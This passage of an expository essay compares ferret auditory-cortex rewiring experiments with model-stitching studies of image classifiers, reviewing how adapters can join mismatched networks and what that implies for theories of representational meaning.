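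### Was the capacity already there?

When the ferret results came out, Sur concluded that other areas of cortex could in principle, though not yet in practice, take over the function of a damaged visual cortex (Bioprocess Online, 2000).

Makin and Krakauer think neuroscientists have claimed this kind of takeover far too often. They say an area has reorganised only if it gets a new input, performs a computation that it doesn't perform in a normal animal, and affects behaviour by doing so. They argue that in most of the famous cases, the brain just strengthens something it already had. One of their examples comes from Zeiger and colleagues (2021), who studied mice after a stroke had destroyed the small patch of cortex devoted to one whisker. No additional cells in the neighbouring patches began responding to that whisker. Cells that already responded to it did so more strongly, but only when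 the researchers plucked all the other whiskers.

Makin and Krakauer accept that the ferrets' A1 got a new input, developed a new map, and drove behaviour, but they argue that the behaviour didn't depend on the map. A ferret can detect a light without knowing the angle of any edge, so A1 may have performed a generic operation, signal detection, on an unfamiliar input. They note a similar suggestion from the original experimenters, that primary sensory areas may all perform much the same operations whichever sense supplies the input.

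This objection is partly right, since no one showed that the ferrets used A1's orientation map. But telling fine stripes from coarse ones takes more than detecting a light. The new connections within A1 are also hard to describe as a strengthening of an existing arrangement, because they spread in a different direction from those in normal A1. Makin and Krakauer grant that visual input gave A1 an anatomy reminiscent of visual cortex, which fits poorly with their broader claim that cortex can never take on a new function, even early in development.

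Other studies of ferrets also support both sides. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* (2009) reports that 15 to 20 per cent of the cells in the primary auditory areas of ferrets are sensitive to visual stimuli. That supports Makin and Krakauer, because it means some visual input reaches these areas without any surgery. It may also be compatible with the blank images of normal A1, which could miss scattered cells. Meredith and Allman (2012), in *Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex*, damaged the hearing of three young ferrets and later found that 72 per cent of the cells they recorded in core auditory cortex responded to touch, compared with 1 per cent in ferrets with normal hearing. A change that large looks as if touch took over the area, which would count against Makin and Krakauer. But touch signals may always have reached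 those cells too weakly to make them fire, and the recordings don't show whether the ferrets used the responses for anything.

Whichever side of this argument is right, the ferret experiments don't support the idea that a module's meaning stays fixed wherever its inputs come from. If A1 performs a generic operation, neither "sound" nor "light" was ever built into it, so its content must come from its connections to the senses and the rest of the brain. If A1 became a visual area, its content changed because A1 itself changed.

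### A module that goes on learning

The ferrets are a poor guide to what happens when an engineer gives new inputs to frozen weights, because almost nothing in the rewired brain was fixed. A1 grew new internal connections. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999) found in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* that the connections between the two hemispheres also changed. Hurley and Noë cite earlier work in which rewired A1 kept its links with other auditory areas and formed none with visual cortex, so the areas that received its output were mostly the usual ones. But those areas also developed while receiving visual signals, and they could have learned to use them.

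The experiment therefore can't show which part of the brain adapted. A1 may have learned to produce activity so similar to V1's that the rest of the brain would have treated it as visual without changing. Or the changes in A1 may have made little difference, and the areas that receive its output may have learned to treat its activity as a sign of light. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would have to connect the eyes of an adult ferret with normal hearing to its auditory pathway, and test the ferret before its brain had time to change.

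The closest evidence comes from people whose inputs have just changed. Someone who puts on the vibrating device feels only touch at first. Hurley and Noë also discuss goggles that swap left and right, like the prism glasses mentioned earlier. In a case James Taylor described in 1962, the wearer's vision eventually corrected itself, but piecemeal and with practice. After a lot of cycling, buildings appeared on the correct side while the writing on their signs was still reversed. In both cases, the brain first interprets the new input in the old way, and the interpretation changes with learning.

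A receiver that can't learn might therefore keep its old interpretation. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because it comes from reports of experience by people whose brains were already adapting. Still, the ferrets' success isn't a reason to expect a frozen language model to treat images as images, because the adapter has to do all the learning and can rely only on operations the receiver already performs. If Makin and Krakauer are right that A1 applied a generic operation to light, something similar could happen in a frozen network, but not the rewiring that Sharma and colleagues measured inside A1.

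## Joining the front of one image classifier to the back of another

With artificial networks, an experimenter can rule out the kind of adaptation that made the ferret experiments hard to interpret. In model stitching, a researcher takes the first layers of one trained network and the last layers of another, freezes both, and trains only a small adapter between them. The early studies used image classifiers, which take in a photograph and output a probability for each category on a fixed list. A joined network can classify photographs well even when its halves plainly don't correspond, so good performance doesn't show that the two original networks represented the same things.

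### The method

Let F be the first i layers of the sender, R the first j layers of the receiver, and G the receiver's remaining layers. On its own, the receiver computes G(R(x)) for a photograph x. The joined network computes

G(T(F(x))),

where T is the adapter, or stitching layer. R plays no part in the joined network, but R(x) is still useful as a record of what G normally gets for that photograph.

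*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to find T. Task-loss matching trains T to make the joined network output either the correct category (hard labels) or the probabilities that the receiver itself gives for the photograph (soft labels). Direct matching fits T to turn the sender's activations into the receiver's own activations for the same photograph, without using the joined network's final output. In the table, p(x) = G(R(x)) is the receiver's own output, q(x) = G(T(F(x))) is the joined network's output, and y is the correct category.

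| Objective | What training minimises, on average over the photographs |
|---|---|
| Hard-label matching | −log q_y(x) |
| Soft-label matching | −Σ_c p_c(x) log q_c(x), summed over the categories c |
| Direct matching | ‖T(F(x)) − R(x)‖² |

The toy digit reader from earlier can show how these objectives differ. This time the sender also reads digits, and it outputs (1, 0) for a seven and (0, 1) for a one, as the reader's original front layers did. Suppose the reader gives "seven" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(z1 − z2)), which is above one half exactly when z1 is larger than z2. Here are three possible adapters, with their losses for a handwritten seven. The losses for a one are the same.

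| Adapter output for (a, b) | Vector for a seven | Hard-label loss | Soft-label loss | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | (1, 0) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0 |
| (a + 100, b + 100) | (101, 100) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 20,000 |
| (5a − 5b, 5b − 5a) | (5, −5) | 0.00005 | 2.69 | 41 |

All three adapters make the joined network answer correctly. Hard-label training would push the adapter towards the third, because a bigger gap between z1 and z2 raises the probability of the right answer, but the reader never received anything like (5, −5) in its original network. Soft-label training would avoid such a large gap but wouldn't favor either of the first two adapters over the other. Only direct matching picks out the vector that the reader normally gets.

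The adapter also has to be simple. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), who introduced stitching layers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, point out that a suitable map always exists if the sender's activations preserve everything about the photograph, since the map could reconstruct the photograph from F(x) and then run R on it.

Most researchers use an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each, and the usual adapter is a 1 by 1 convolution, which applies the same affine map at every position. It can mix the numbers within a position but can't move information from one part of the picture to another.

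### Early successes

Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three others, as the receiver. One sender was trained on ImageNet, the same collection of photographs that AlexNet was trained on. Another was trained on the Places collection to recognise places such as kitchens or beaches, and a third was trained on both collections. The researchers trained the adapters with hard labels and tested the joined networks on ImageNet, where AlexNet alone gets 57 per cent of images right with its first guess.

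| Joined after convolutional layer | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 54% | 53% | 54% |
| 3 | 54% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 54% | 46% | 51% |
| 5 | 50% | 35% | 48% |

When Lenc and Vedaldi connected the halves with no adapter, accuracy fell below 1 per cent. In the early layers, an adapter that applied a simple map was enough to translate between the networks. They concluded that the first two layers contain generic descriptions of images, while the fifth is more specific to the task.

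Csiszárik and colleagues joined pairs of networks that had the same architecture but were trained from different random starting weights. With task-loss matching, the joined networks usually came close to the receiver's own accuracy. The worst result, from joining ResNet-20 networks after the first layer, was 80 per cent of the receiver's accuracy. They also joined a sender trained on ImageNet to a receiver trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled yes or no for 40 attributes. Even at the last layer they tried, the joined network kept 97 per cent of the receiver's accuracy. Giving the more common answer for every attribute already achieves 88 per cent of that accuracy, so the joined network kept about three quarters of the receiver's advantage over this kind of guessing.

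In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used stitching to decide between two views of training. In the "snowflakes" view, every successful network works in its own way. In the "Anna Karenina" view, named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike, successful networks develop roughly the same internal representations. They measured the stitching penalty, the joined network's error minus the receiver's own error.

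Joining two networks that differed only in their random starts lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points at any layer. The drop was at most 5 points when the sender was trained on unlabelled photographs and the receiver on labelled ones. The first half of a network trained only to tell animals from objects could feed a receiver that distinguished ten categories, with almost no loss of accuracy. When the sender was trained on 25,000 photographs and the receiver on only 10,000, the joined network did better than the receiver alone.

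Bansal and colleagues worried that the adapter might be learning the task by itself, so they repeated the procedure with an untrained sender. The penalty was high when they joined the networks at late layers but low at early ones. This control supports their results for the late layers but complicates those for the early layers, where random weights did nearly as well as trained ones. The researchers take this to mean that trained early layers behave much like random ones, and they note that a standard similarity measure gives the same result. But it also means that a low penalty at an early layer is very little evidence of what the sender has learned. A sender that processes birdsong or plain noise would be an even harder control.

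### From usable to similar

Bansal and colleagues concluded that separately trained networks have "essentially the same internal representations". We can reconstruct their argument as follows. The joined network performs about as well as the receiver. The adapter is too simple to account for much of this performance, so the sender's activations must contain the information the receiver needs, in a form it can use. Therefore the sender and the receiver represent similar things.

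The last step also assumes that the receiver can do well only on activations that represent the same things as the ones it normally gets. Bansal and colleagues come close to stating this assumption when they say that two networks with the same architecture but very different internal representations would fail their test. Csiszárik and colleagues are more careful. They use "functional similarity" to mean that one network can do its task with another's activations, and they distinguish this from similarity between the activations themselves.

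*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. It is 1 for a perfect match, and it reliably finds corresponding layers in networks that started from different random weights. Csiszárik and colleagues joined a network to itself with an adapter that at first changed nothing, then trained the adapter to lower the CKA while keeping the network's answers correct. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 between separately trained networks of a similar kind, and accuracy hardly changed. The receiver could therefore perform well on activations arranged quite differently from its own.

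Late layers might also be easy to join simply because both networks have learned to output the same categories, so their last layers have to separate photographs in the same way. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) compares neurons in separately trained networks and finds almost no single neurons or small groups that match. Layers near the output are similar overall, but the paper attributes this to their alignment with the output, not to any deeper similarity in what they represent.

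### Late layers feeding early ones

If a good result depends on matching representations, a layer near the end of one network shouldn't be able to replace a layer near the start of another. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model Stitching* with 16 small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They joined every network to every other at every combination of blocks and trained the adapters on the task.

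Accuracy stayed near 90 per cent whenever the sender's layer came at the same relative depth as the receiver's or later, however far apart the two were. The researchers had expected each layer to work well only with its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours. Early layers did not work as substitutes for late ones, unsurprisingly, because such a joined network skips some of the processing. Untrained senders and receivers gave low accuracy, except in some combinations near the ends of the networks, so the adapters couldn't have learned the whole task by themselves.

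Hernandez and colleagues suggest two explanations. The late layers might still contain the photograph's fine detail, in which case the adapter could recover what an early layer normally supplies. Or the adapter might be "hacking" the receiver by giving it unusual activations that happen to lead to the right answer. By a late layer, the sender's activations largely identify the photograph's category, such as "frog". The adapter then needs only ten patterns, one for each category, that the rest of the receiver will turn into the correct answers. These patterns don't have to resemble the activations that photographs in those categories normally produce at that point in the receiver.

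The researchers tried to test the hacking explanation by training a second set of adapters with direct matching and comparing the two sets of outputs. The adapters trained on the task usually produced activations further from the receiver's own, but the difference was smaller and less consistent than the researchers had predicted. They did not claim to have confirmed the hypothesis. They also joined various sender layers to the start of a receiver, so that the adapter's output was a picture they could look at. The pictures got coarser as the sender's layer got later, but the researchers found no other pattern in them.

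If hacking does occur, the use view again requires deciding how far downstream a vector's readers extend. Early layers of image classifiers typically detect things like curves and edges. Suppose an adapter passes "frog" from a late layer of the sender into an early layer of the receiver, and the receiver's final output is "frog". The receiver's next layer still applies operations that training fitted to curves and edges. This suggests labeling the vector "edges" if only the next layer counts as a reader, and "frog" if the readers extend to the final output. This case is easier for the source view, since the vector carries information about frogs wherever it arrives.

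### Matching activations instead of answers

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for hacking. They used CIFAR-10 to train ten copies each of ResNet-18, a convolutional network with eight blocks, and ViT-Ti, a small transformer with twelve. ViT-Ti divides each image into patches and exchanges information between them.

The first experiment tested whether stitching could identify corresponding layers. Within a single network, the best substitute for each layer should be the layer itself. Between two copies trained from different random weights, it should be the layer at the same position in the other copy. The table shows the percentage of layers for which each method picked the right match, judging by the joined network's accuracy, with CKA for comparison.

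| | ResNet-18, same network | ViT-Ti, same network | ResNet-18, two networks | ViT-Ti, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Random choice | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Task-loss matching often ranked some other layer above the layer itself. This could happen if nearly every combination reaches almost full accuracy, because tiny differences would then decide the ranking. In that case, we couldn't use accuracy after task-loss matching to determine which layers correspond. Direct matching did much better for ResNet-18, but it was hardly better than chance between two separately trained transformers.

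Balogh and Jelasity then tested whether the adapters were producing abnormal activations. For each layer, they trained a separate network to distinguish the receiver's ordinary activations from those caused by unrelated images. They then applied this detector to the adapter's output and the receiver's ordinary activations. A score of 0.5 meant it couldn't tell them apart, and 1 meant it always could. With task-loss matching, many scores were close to 1, even when the joined network was very accurate. This happened for some layers joined to themselves, where training moved the adapter away from the identity map it started as. With direct matching, activations looked abnormal only when accuracy was low.

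The comparison is convincing about task-loss matching, at least for small image classifiers. Training on the task began from the directly matched adapter, so the training must have made the activations abnormal. The toy reader's move from (1, 0) to (5, −5) shows the same effect. Balogh and Jelasity still think task-loss matching can be evidence against similarity. If even an adapter trained on the answers can't make the joined network work, the sender probably lacks something that the receiver needs.

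They recommend direct matching because it accounts for both the activations and the receiver's performance. They also gradually removed information from a layer and checked whether each similarity measure fell along with the layer's usefulness to a simple classifier. Across three photo datasets and both architectures, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.92 for direct matching, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. They left task-loss matching out of this test.

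Direct matching can also fail when the networks are compatible, because it weights all differences in activations equally. Suppose a receiver's layer contained a thousand random numbers that later layers ignored. Direct matching would penalise an adapter for failing to reproduce them, but task-loss matching would not. Lenc and Vedaldi had found a similar problem when they trained maps to undo the effect of flipping a photograph. From the third layer on, direct matching brought the activations closer to the originals but produced more classification errors than training on the task.

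The studies also disagree about how well direct matching works. Csiszárik and colleagues found that it worked fairly well at many layers and badly at several. Hernandez and colleagues couldn't get high accuracy from it, even with thirty passes through the data instead of four. This may be partly because Hernandez and colleagues trained their adapters step by step, whereas Csiszárik and colleagues and Balogh and Jelasity calculated the best-fitting map exactly.

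When direct matching succeeds, it supports a claim about meaning that accuracy alone can't. The same frog photograph produces nearly the same vector, at the same place in the receiver, as it would have in the receiver's original network. The cause of the vector and the receiver's use of it are both unchanged, so the source, use and joint views again give the same label. But direct matching needs R(x), so it can be used only if the receiver's own front layers can process the sender's inputs.

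### Joining without a trained adapter

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid training an adapter at all. They choose a set of examples, called anchors, and describe each new input by how similar its activations are to those of each anchor. If e(x) is a network's activation vector for x and a₁, …, aₙ are the anchors, the relative representation of x is

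r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₙ))),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The method relies on an assumption that networks trained in similar ways arrange their inputs at the same angles to one another, even if one arrangement is a rotated, mirrored or rescaled version of the other.

Suppose one network maps two anchors to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a new photograph to (0.6, 0.8). The photograph's relative representation, which consists of its cosines with the two anchors, is (0.6, 0.8). A second network has the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, so it maps the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the photograph to (−0.8, 0.6). The raw vectors differ, but the cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8. A receiver trained on these cosines can therefore take them from either network.

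Moschella and colleagues tested this with frozen image networks trained on ImageNet and small classifiers trained to sort their outputs into the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100. One classifier scored 92 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure with the network it had learned from. When they replaced that network with a different one, it scored 81 using relative representations and 6 using raw activations. The same replacement was less successful on ImageNet's own categories, where the score fell from 79 to 45 with relative representations and was close to zero with raw activations, so the angles evidently differ somewhat between networks.

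They also worked with networks that compress a picture into a short list of numbers and then redraw it. Joining halves from separate training runs gave bad pictures when the second half received raw activations. With one type of network, the variational autoencoder, the pictures were recognisable but wrong, because the second half decoded the numbers using the code it had learned with its original first half.

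Stitching with relative representations uses no trained adapter between the networks, so a good result can't come from an adapter that has learned to produce whatever vectors give the right answers. But the receiver in these experiments was trained from the start on similarities to the anchors. The results therefore don't show how an ordinary receiver, trained on raw activations, would respond to vectors from another network.

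The anchors also partly replace the adapter. Both networks must use them in the same order. In the example above, swapping the two anchors for only one network would change that network's description of the photograph to (0.8, 0.6). Pairing anchors is easy with two image networks, since both can process the same photographs. When the inputs are of different kinds, someone has to decide which anchors go together. Moschella and colleagues did this for product reviews in different languages by pairing each review with its translation.

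## Colour patches, birdsong and random noise fed to trained image classifiers

The early stitching studies mostly joined networks that may well have represented similar things, so they provide little evidence about joining networks that plainly represent different things. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, joined networks they had trained to rely on different evidence, and then networks with no subject matter in common. Many of the joined networks scored at least as well as the receiver alone. Smith and Marcu (2024), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, had already argued that two networks can reach the same conclusion from very different information.

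### Digits on coloured backgrounds

Smith and colleagues added coloured backgrounds to images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used ten colours, one for each digit, and varied each colour slightly between images so that a network couldn't memorise exact pixel values. They could control what a network learned to use by changing how they paired colours with digits.

| Training set | What an image shows | What the network learns to report |
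|---|---|---|
| Correlated | a digit on the colour assigned to it | the digit, from its shape, its colour or both |
| Digit | a digit on a random colour | the digit |
| Colour | a digit on a random colour | the colour |
| Colour-Only | a plain patch of colour | the colour |
| Greyscale | a digit in shades of grey | the digit |

The networks were ResNet-18s. The adapter was a 1 by 1 convolution with a rescaling step on each side, and the researchers tried it at five positions. They called two networks compatible at a position if the joined network was at least as accurate as the receiver alone.

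The first experiment followed the usual procedure and used the Correlated images, in which colour and shape both give the answer, to train and test the adapters. The results below are for the Digit network joined to each of three partners before the first residual block.

| Partner | Partner alone | Partner feeds Digit network | Digit network feeds partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
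| Colour | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Colour-Only | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

The Digit network alone scored 97.8 per cent, so all three partners improved it, including the one trained only on plain colours. Digit and Colour-Only improved each other, so a gain of this kind can't always mean that the sender's representation is better than the receiver's, although Bansal and colleagues had treated it as a sign of that. Feeding the Digit network its own activations through an adapter also raised its score, to 99.5 per cent, so the adapter was evidently doing more than aligning two sets of activations.

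These results don't yet prove that the receiver relied on colour. The Correlated images also contain digits, and a sender trained on colours might still pass on some information about shape, especially from its early layers. The receiver could have used that information to recognise the digits.

### A digit classifier that sorts colours

To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used the greyscale digit classifier as the receiver and the Colour-Only network as the sender, and trained and tested the adapter only on plain colour patches. No image contained a digit, so no information about a digit's shape could reach the receiver. The receiver scored 99.0 per cent on its own digits, and the joined network classified the colours with 100 per cent accuracy at every position. This experiment reproduces the earlier toy example of the red patch and the digit reader with real networks.

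The sender's training did not affect the result. The joined network still scored 100 per cent at every position when the researchers replaced the sender with an untrained network, and also when the greyscale classifier supplied activations to its own later layers. Plain colours are easy to separate even after passing through random weights. The test still shows that the later layers of a network trained on the shapes of grey digits can complete a task that involves no shapes.

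However, the 99.0 per cent score is for reading digits, while the 100 per cent score is for naming colours, a task the receiver was never trained on. In the usual procedure, the adapter learns the receiver's own task. Smith and colleagues say they departed from this deliberately because they saw no other way to exclude leaked information. Information can still leak in their Correlated tests, which use the receiver's task, and the colour-patch test excludes leaks only by changing the task. Someone who wants to keep using stitching could accept both results and insist that the adapter be trained only on the receiver's task. That wouldn't help much if the images for that task contain unnoticed correlations, as real photographs often do.

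Another experiment changed only the labels. The researchers cut a greyscale classifier in two, rejoined the halves with an adapter, and trained the adapter on the original digits with every label moved up by one, so that a picture of a seven counted as an eight. This worked well when the cut was at the later positions and somewhat less well at the early ones. The network must produce different activations for a seven and an eight to tell them apart, yet the adapter could turn the activations for a seven into activations that the network's second half classified as an eight.

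### Noise, repainted photographs and birdsong

Smith and colleagues showed that a sender isn't needed. They generated ten random vectors, one per class, and made 6,000 training examples of each class by adding a little random noise to that class's vector. At one of the positions, each vector had 3,136 numbers. They then trained an adapter to feed these vectors into the Digit network, and the result met their standard for compatibility.

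They then tested ResNet-50, a larger network, on more realistic tasks. One network had been trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and another on Stylized ImageNet, whose photographs are repainted so that local texture no longer predicts the category and the network has to rely on shape. A third had been trained to recognise ten kinds of bird from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. For the noise test they made 1,000 clusters, one for each ImageNet category. The table gives the percentage of correct first guesses.

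| Joined before | ImageNet into Stylized | Stylized into ImageNet | ImageNet into birdsong | Noise into ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 58.4 | 10.6 | 15.4 | 4.8 |
| Block 2 | 58.6 | 11.2 | 19.0 | 4.1 |
| Block 3 | 61.5 | 17.6 | 25.0 | 96.6 |
| Block 4 | 65.3 | 30.3 | 46.2 | 100 |
| Block 5 | 70.4 | 45.5 | 75.6 | 100 |
| Final layer | 74.3 | 49.2 | 88.4 | 100 |
| Score to beat | 60.2 | 76.1 | 78.0 | 76.1 |

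In the birdsong column, the joined network takes photographs from ten ImageNet categories and outputs the names of ten birds. It beat the birdsong network's own score only when the join came just before the final layer, where the receiver contributes just one matrix with ten outputs. An affine adapter followed by such a matrix can compute any linear classifier of the sender's activations, as long as the matrix's ten rows are linearly independent. The 88.4 per cent score therefore measures how well a linear classifier can sort the sender's activations, and the receiver's training on birds contributes almost nothing. The noise results are more impressive because, at block 3, several trained blocks of the receiver still lie between the adapter and the output.

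Texture-based activations worked in the shape-based network from block 3 onwards, but shape-based activations never reached the required score in the texture-based network. Smith and colleagues suspect that the Stylized network doesn't separate its categories well enough, since it classifies only 56 per cent of its own repainted pictures correctly. The result also depends on the baseline. If the joined network only has to beat the ImageNet network's score on repainted pictures, which is 7 per cent, it passes at every position.

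### Clothes redrawn as digits

Smith and colleagues also joined autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a list of numbers (128 here) and redraw it from that list. They trained one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and another on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), then joined the half that compresses clothes to the half that redraws digits.

There is no correct digit for a coat, so the researchers had to choose targets for the adapter. In one version, they paired whole categories, such as bags with zeros and coats with ones, then paired pictures at random within each category. The joined network produced blurry digits, probably because the best response to random pairing is an average of all the digits in a category. In the other version, they used no categories. They passed a batch of clothes through the adapter, compared the resulting lists with those for a batch of digits,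 and found the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. They then trained the adapter to bring each pair closer together. This version produced clearer digits. The researchers also got digits from an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. They judged all these pictures by eye, so there are no scores to compare.

In the version without categories, the researchers chose a rule instead of choosing a digit for each coat, and the pairing followed from where the two sets of vectors happened to lie. This complicates the earlier point that someone has to decide which input goes with which output, but it doesn't make it any more plausible that a particular coat means a particular digit.

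### Why separate clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think most of these combinations worked because the sender's activations formed well-separated clusters, one for each class. An adapter can then move each cluster to a place where the receiver already gives a suitable answer, regardless of what caused the inputs to cluster.

A small example shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose a sender outputs (0, 0) for red, (1, 0) for green and (0, 1) for blue. The receiver normally gets (2, 2) for a three, (5, 2) for a seven and (2, 6) for an eight, and it answers with whichever digit is nearest. The adapter

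T(a, b) = (2 + 3a, 2 + 4b)

sends red to "three", green to "seven" and blue to "eight". Another affine adapter,

T′(a, b) = (5 − 3a − 3b, 2 + 4a),

sends red to "seven", green to "eight" and blue to "three". There is an equally simple adapter for each of the six possible pairings. Small variations don't matter much either: under T, an unusual red at (0.1, 0.1) arrives at (2.3, 2.4), which is still closest to a three.

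An affine map can send only a limited number of points to arbitrary targets. In two dimensions, it can send three points that don't lie on a line anywhere, but this fixes where any fourth point goes. In d dimensions the limit is d + 1 points, so ten classes need only nine dimensions, and the layers in these networks have far more. A 1 by 1 convolution is less flexible than this suggests because it can't treat positions in the grid differently, but it also doesn't have to hit exact targets.

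To check their explanation, Smith and colleagues widened the noise clusters. With a greyscale receiver, accuracy fell from 99.7 per cent at a radius of 0.5 to 96.0 per cent at a radius of 1, a small fall but in the direction they expected. They don't claim that any two networks can be joined. With VGG19, an older architecture, receivers trained on colours gave very uneven results when fed noise, and one network's accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 per cent depending on the adapter's initialisation.

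To restrict the adapter further, the researchers penalised large weights in it. They then compared a colour network feeding a digit network with the same colour network feeding itself. Under a mild penalty, both combinations scored at least 99.9 per cent at every position. A penalty ten times stronger lowered both scores, but the mismatched pair did better than the matched one at four of the six positions. The penalty therefore didn't separate networks that use the same evidence from networks that don't.

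The researchers also looked for signs that the receiver handled senders differently. Just after the join, they estimated the rank of the receiver's activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. They did this by counting the singular values of the covariance matrix that were at least a thousandth of the largest. At the joins before the second and third blocks, the Digit and Correlated senders gave clearly different ranks, and noise gave a different rank from any trained sender. Two combinations with equal accuracy can therefore differ inside the receiver. But the rank also changed when they joined the Digit network to itself, so a difference in rank doesn't by itself mean that the senders carry different information about the picture.

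### What a colour means to a digit reader

Smith and colleagues count two representations as different if they capture different patterns in the input, which is close to the source view. Their experiments are strong evidence against inferring a shared source from a good stitching score, but weaker evidence against people who use "functional similarity" to mean only that one network's activations can do a job in another. *KLAS* (2026), which concerns stitching networks to balance accuracy against the amount of computation, still takes high functional similarity to imply that the sender has enough task-relevant information for the receiver. That is true of the greyscale receiver and the colour patches if the task is sorting colours, but not if it is the task the receiver originally learned.

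The four views divide over a red patch much as they did in the toy example. The source view gives "red", the use view gives a digit unless the researcher counts as the reader, and the observer-relative view allows either. The joined network arguably has a new function, because the researchers trained the adapter to name colours and the network did so perfectly. This gives the joint view a better case for "red" than it had in the toy example.

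The noise is harder for the source view to explain because no object in the world causes it. The vectors still carry information, but only about which of the ten clusters a program drew them from. Millikan and Shea would disagree about a state that has a use but carries no information, and this experiment doesn't quite produce one. To produce one, someone would have to feed vectors unrelated to any class to the receiver, which would still output digits.

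The experiment with shifted labels is the cleanest case for comparing the source and use views. The pictures, the sender and the receiver all come from one network, so a difference in training can't explain the result. The vector that leaves the adapter means "seven" on the source view and "eight" on the use view. Both descriptions are accurate about something. The accuracy score counts "eight" as correct, but that doesn't establish which view is right.

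### Matching more of the receiver's layers

If a high score can come from an adapter that has learned the task, one remedy is to stop training adapters on the task. Direct matching does this, but it compares activations only at the join. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, propose comparing activations at the later layers too. Let A_l(x) be the activations at layer l when the receiver processes a picture x by itself, and B_l(x) the activations at the same layer in the joined network. The adapter minimises the average over the training pictures of

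Σ_l c_l ‖B_l(x) − A_l(x)‖ / ‖A_l(x)‖,

where l runs from the join to the last layer before the output. The weights c_l add up to 1 and are normally equal. If all the weight is on the layer at the join, this becomes direct matching, apart from the scaling.

Suppose the receiver normally gets (1, 0) for some picture, and its next layer subtracts the second number from the first, giving 1. One adapter outputs (2, 1) and another outputs (2, −1). Both outputs are √2 away from (1, 0), so direct matching alone gives the two adapters the same loss. But the next layer gives the usual 1 for (2, 1) and 3 for (2, −1). If the loss averages the errors at the two layers, it is about 0.7 for the first adapter and 1.7 for the second, so training would favour the first.

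The researchers tested this partly with adversarial examples, which are pictures with small alterations chosen to make a network fail. They joined two ordinary networks and trained the adapter on altered pictures with the correct answers. The joined network became resistant to alterations in a way that neither original network was, but got worse at ordinary pictures. Adapters trained to match activations didn't have this effect. But when the researchers later tried senders that relied on different evidence, matching more layers wasn't enough. In deep layers, every training objective they tried gave high similarity scores even to a mismatched sender.

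### Pictures that one network cannot tell apart

Their second remedy, presented in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, relies on what a network ignores. A network that responds only to colour should give the same activations for a red 7 and a red 1, while a network that reads digits should give different ones. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) had introduced a method for finding pictures that a network treats alike. They start from random pixels and adjust them step by step until the network's activations are almost the same as for a chosen photograph. They call the photograph and its substitute "identically represented inputs" for that network, though the two may look nothing alike to a person.

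Nanda and colleagues then gave the photographs and their substitutes to another network and used CKA to measure how similar its activations were for the two sets. For two ResNet-18s trained normally from different random weights, this score was only about 0.6, although the usual CKA between the networks was 0.97. For two networks trained to resist adversarial examples, it was about 0.94, the same as their usual CKA. But when they searched for substitutes that made the other network's activations differ as much as possible from those for the photographs, the score fell below 0.1 for every pair, so it depends heavily on how the substitutes are chosen.

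Athanasiadis and colleagues use these substitutes to train the adapter. For each training picture x, they run 200 steps of adjustment to get a substitute x′ that gives almost the same activations in the sender. They then train the adapter on x′, with the receiver's own response to x′ as the target. This response can be its activations at the join, its activations at several layers, or its output probabilities. Finally they test the joined network on ordinary pictures and compare its output probabilities q with the receiver's own, p, using the score

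p·q / max(p·p, q·q),

which is 1 when the two agree exactly.

This method catches a mismatch between, for example, a sender that registers only colour and a receiver that reads digits. In the Correlated images, red always comes with the same digit, so an adapter can learn to turn red into that digit. In the substitutes, red can come with any digit or with a meaningless pattern. The sender's activations are then the same each time while the receiver's responses vary, so no adapter can predict those responses from the activations. If the sender and receiver ignore the same things, the receiver responds to x′ much as it does to x, and the adapter learns something that also works for ordinary pictures. The correct category of the original picture can't serve as the target, because the receiver's response to the substitute then plays no part in training. When the researchers tried it, the results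 were like those of standard stitching.

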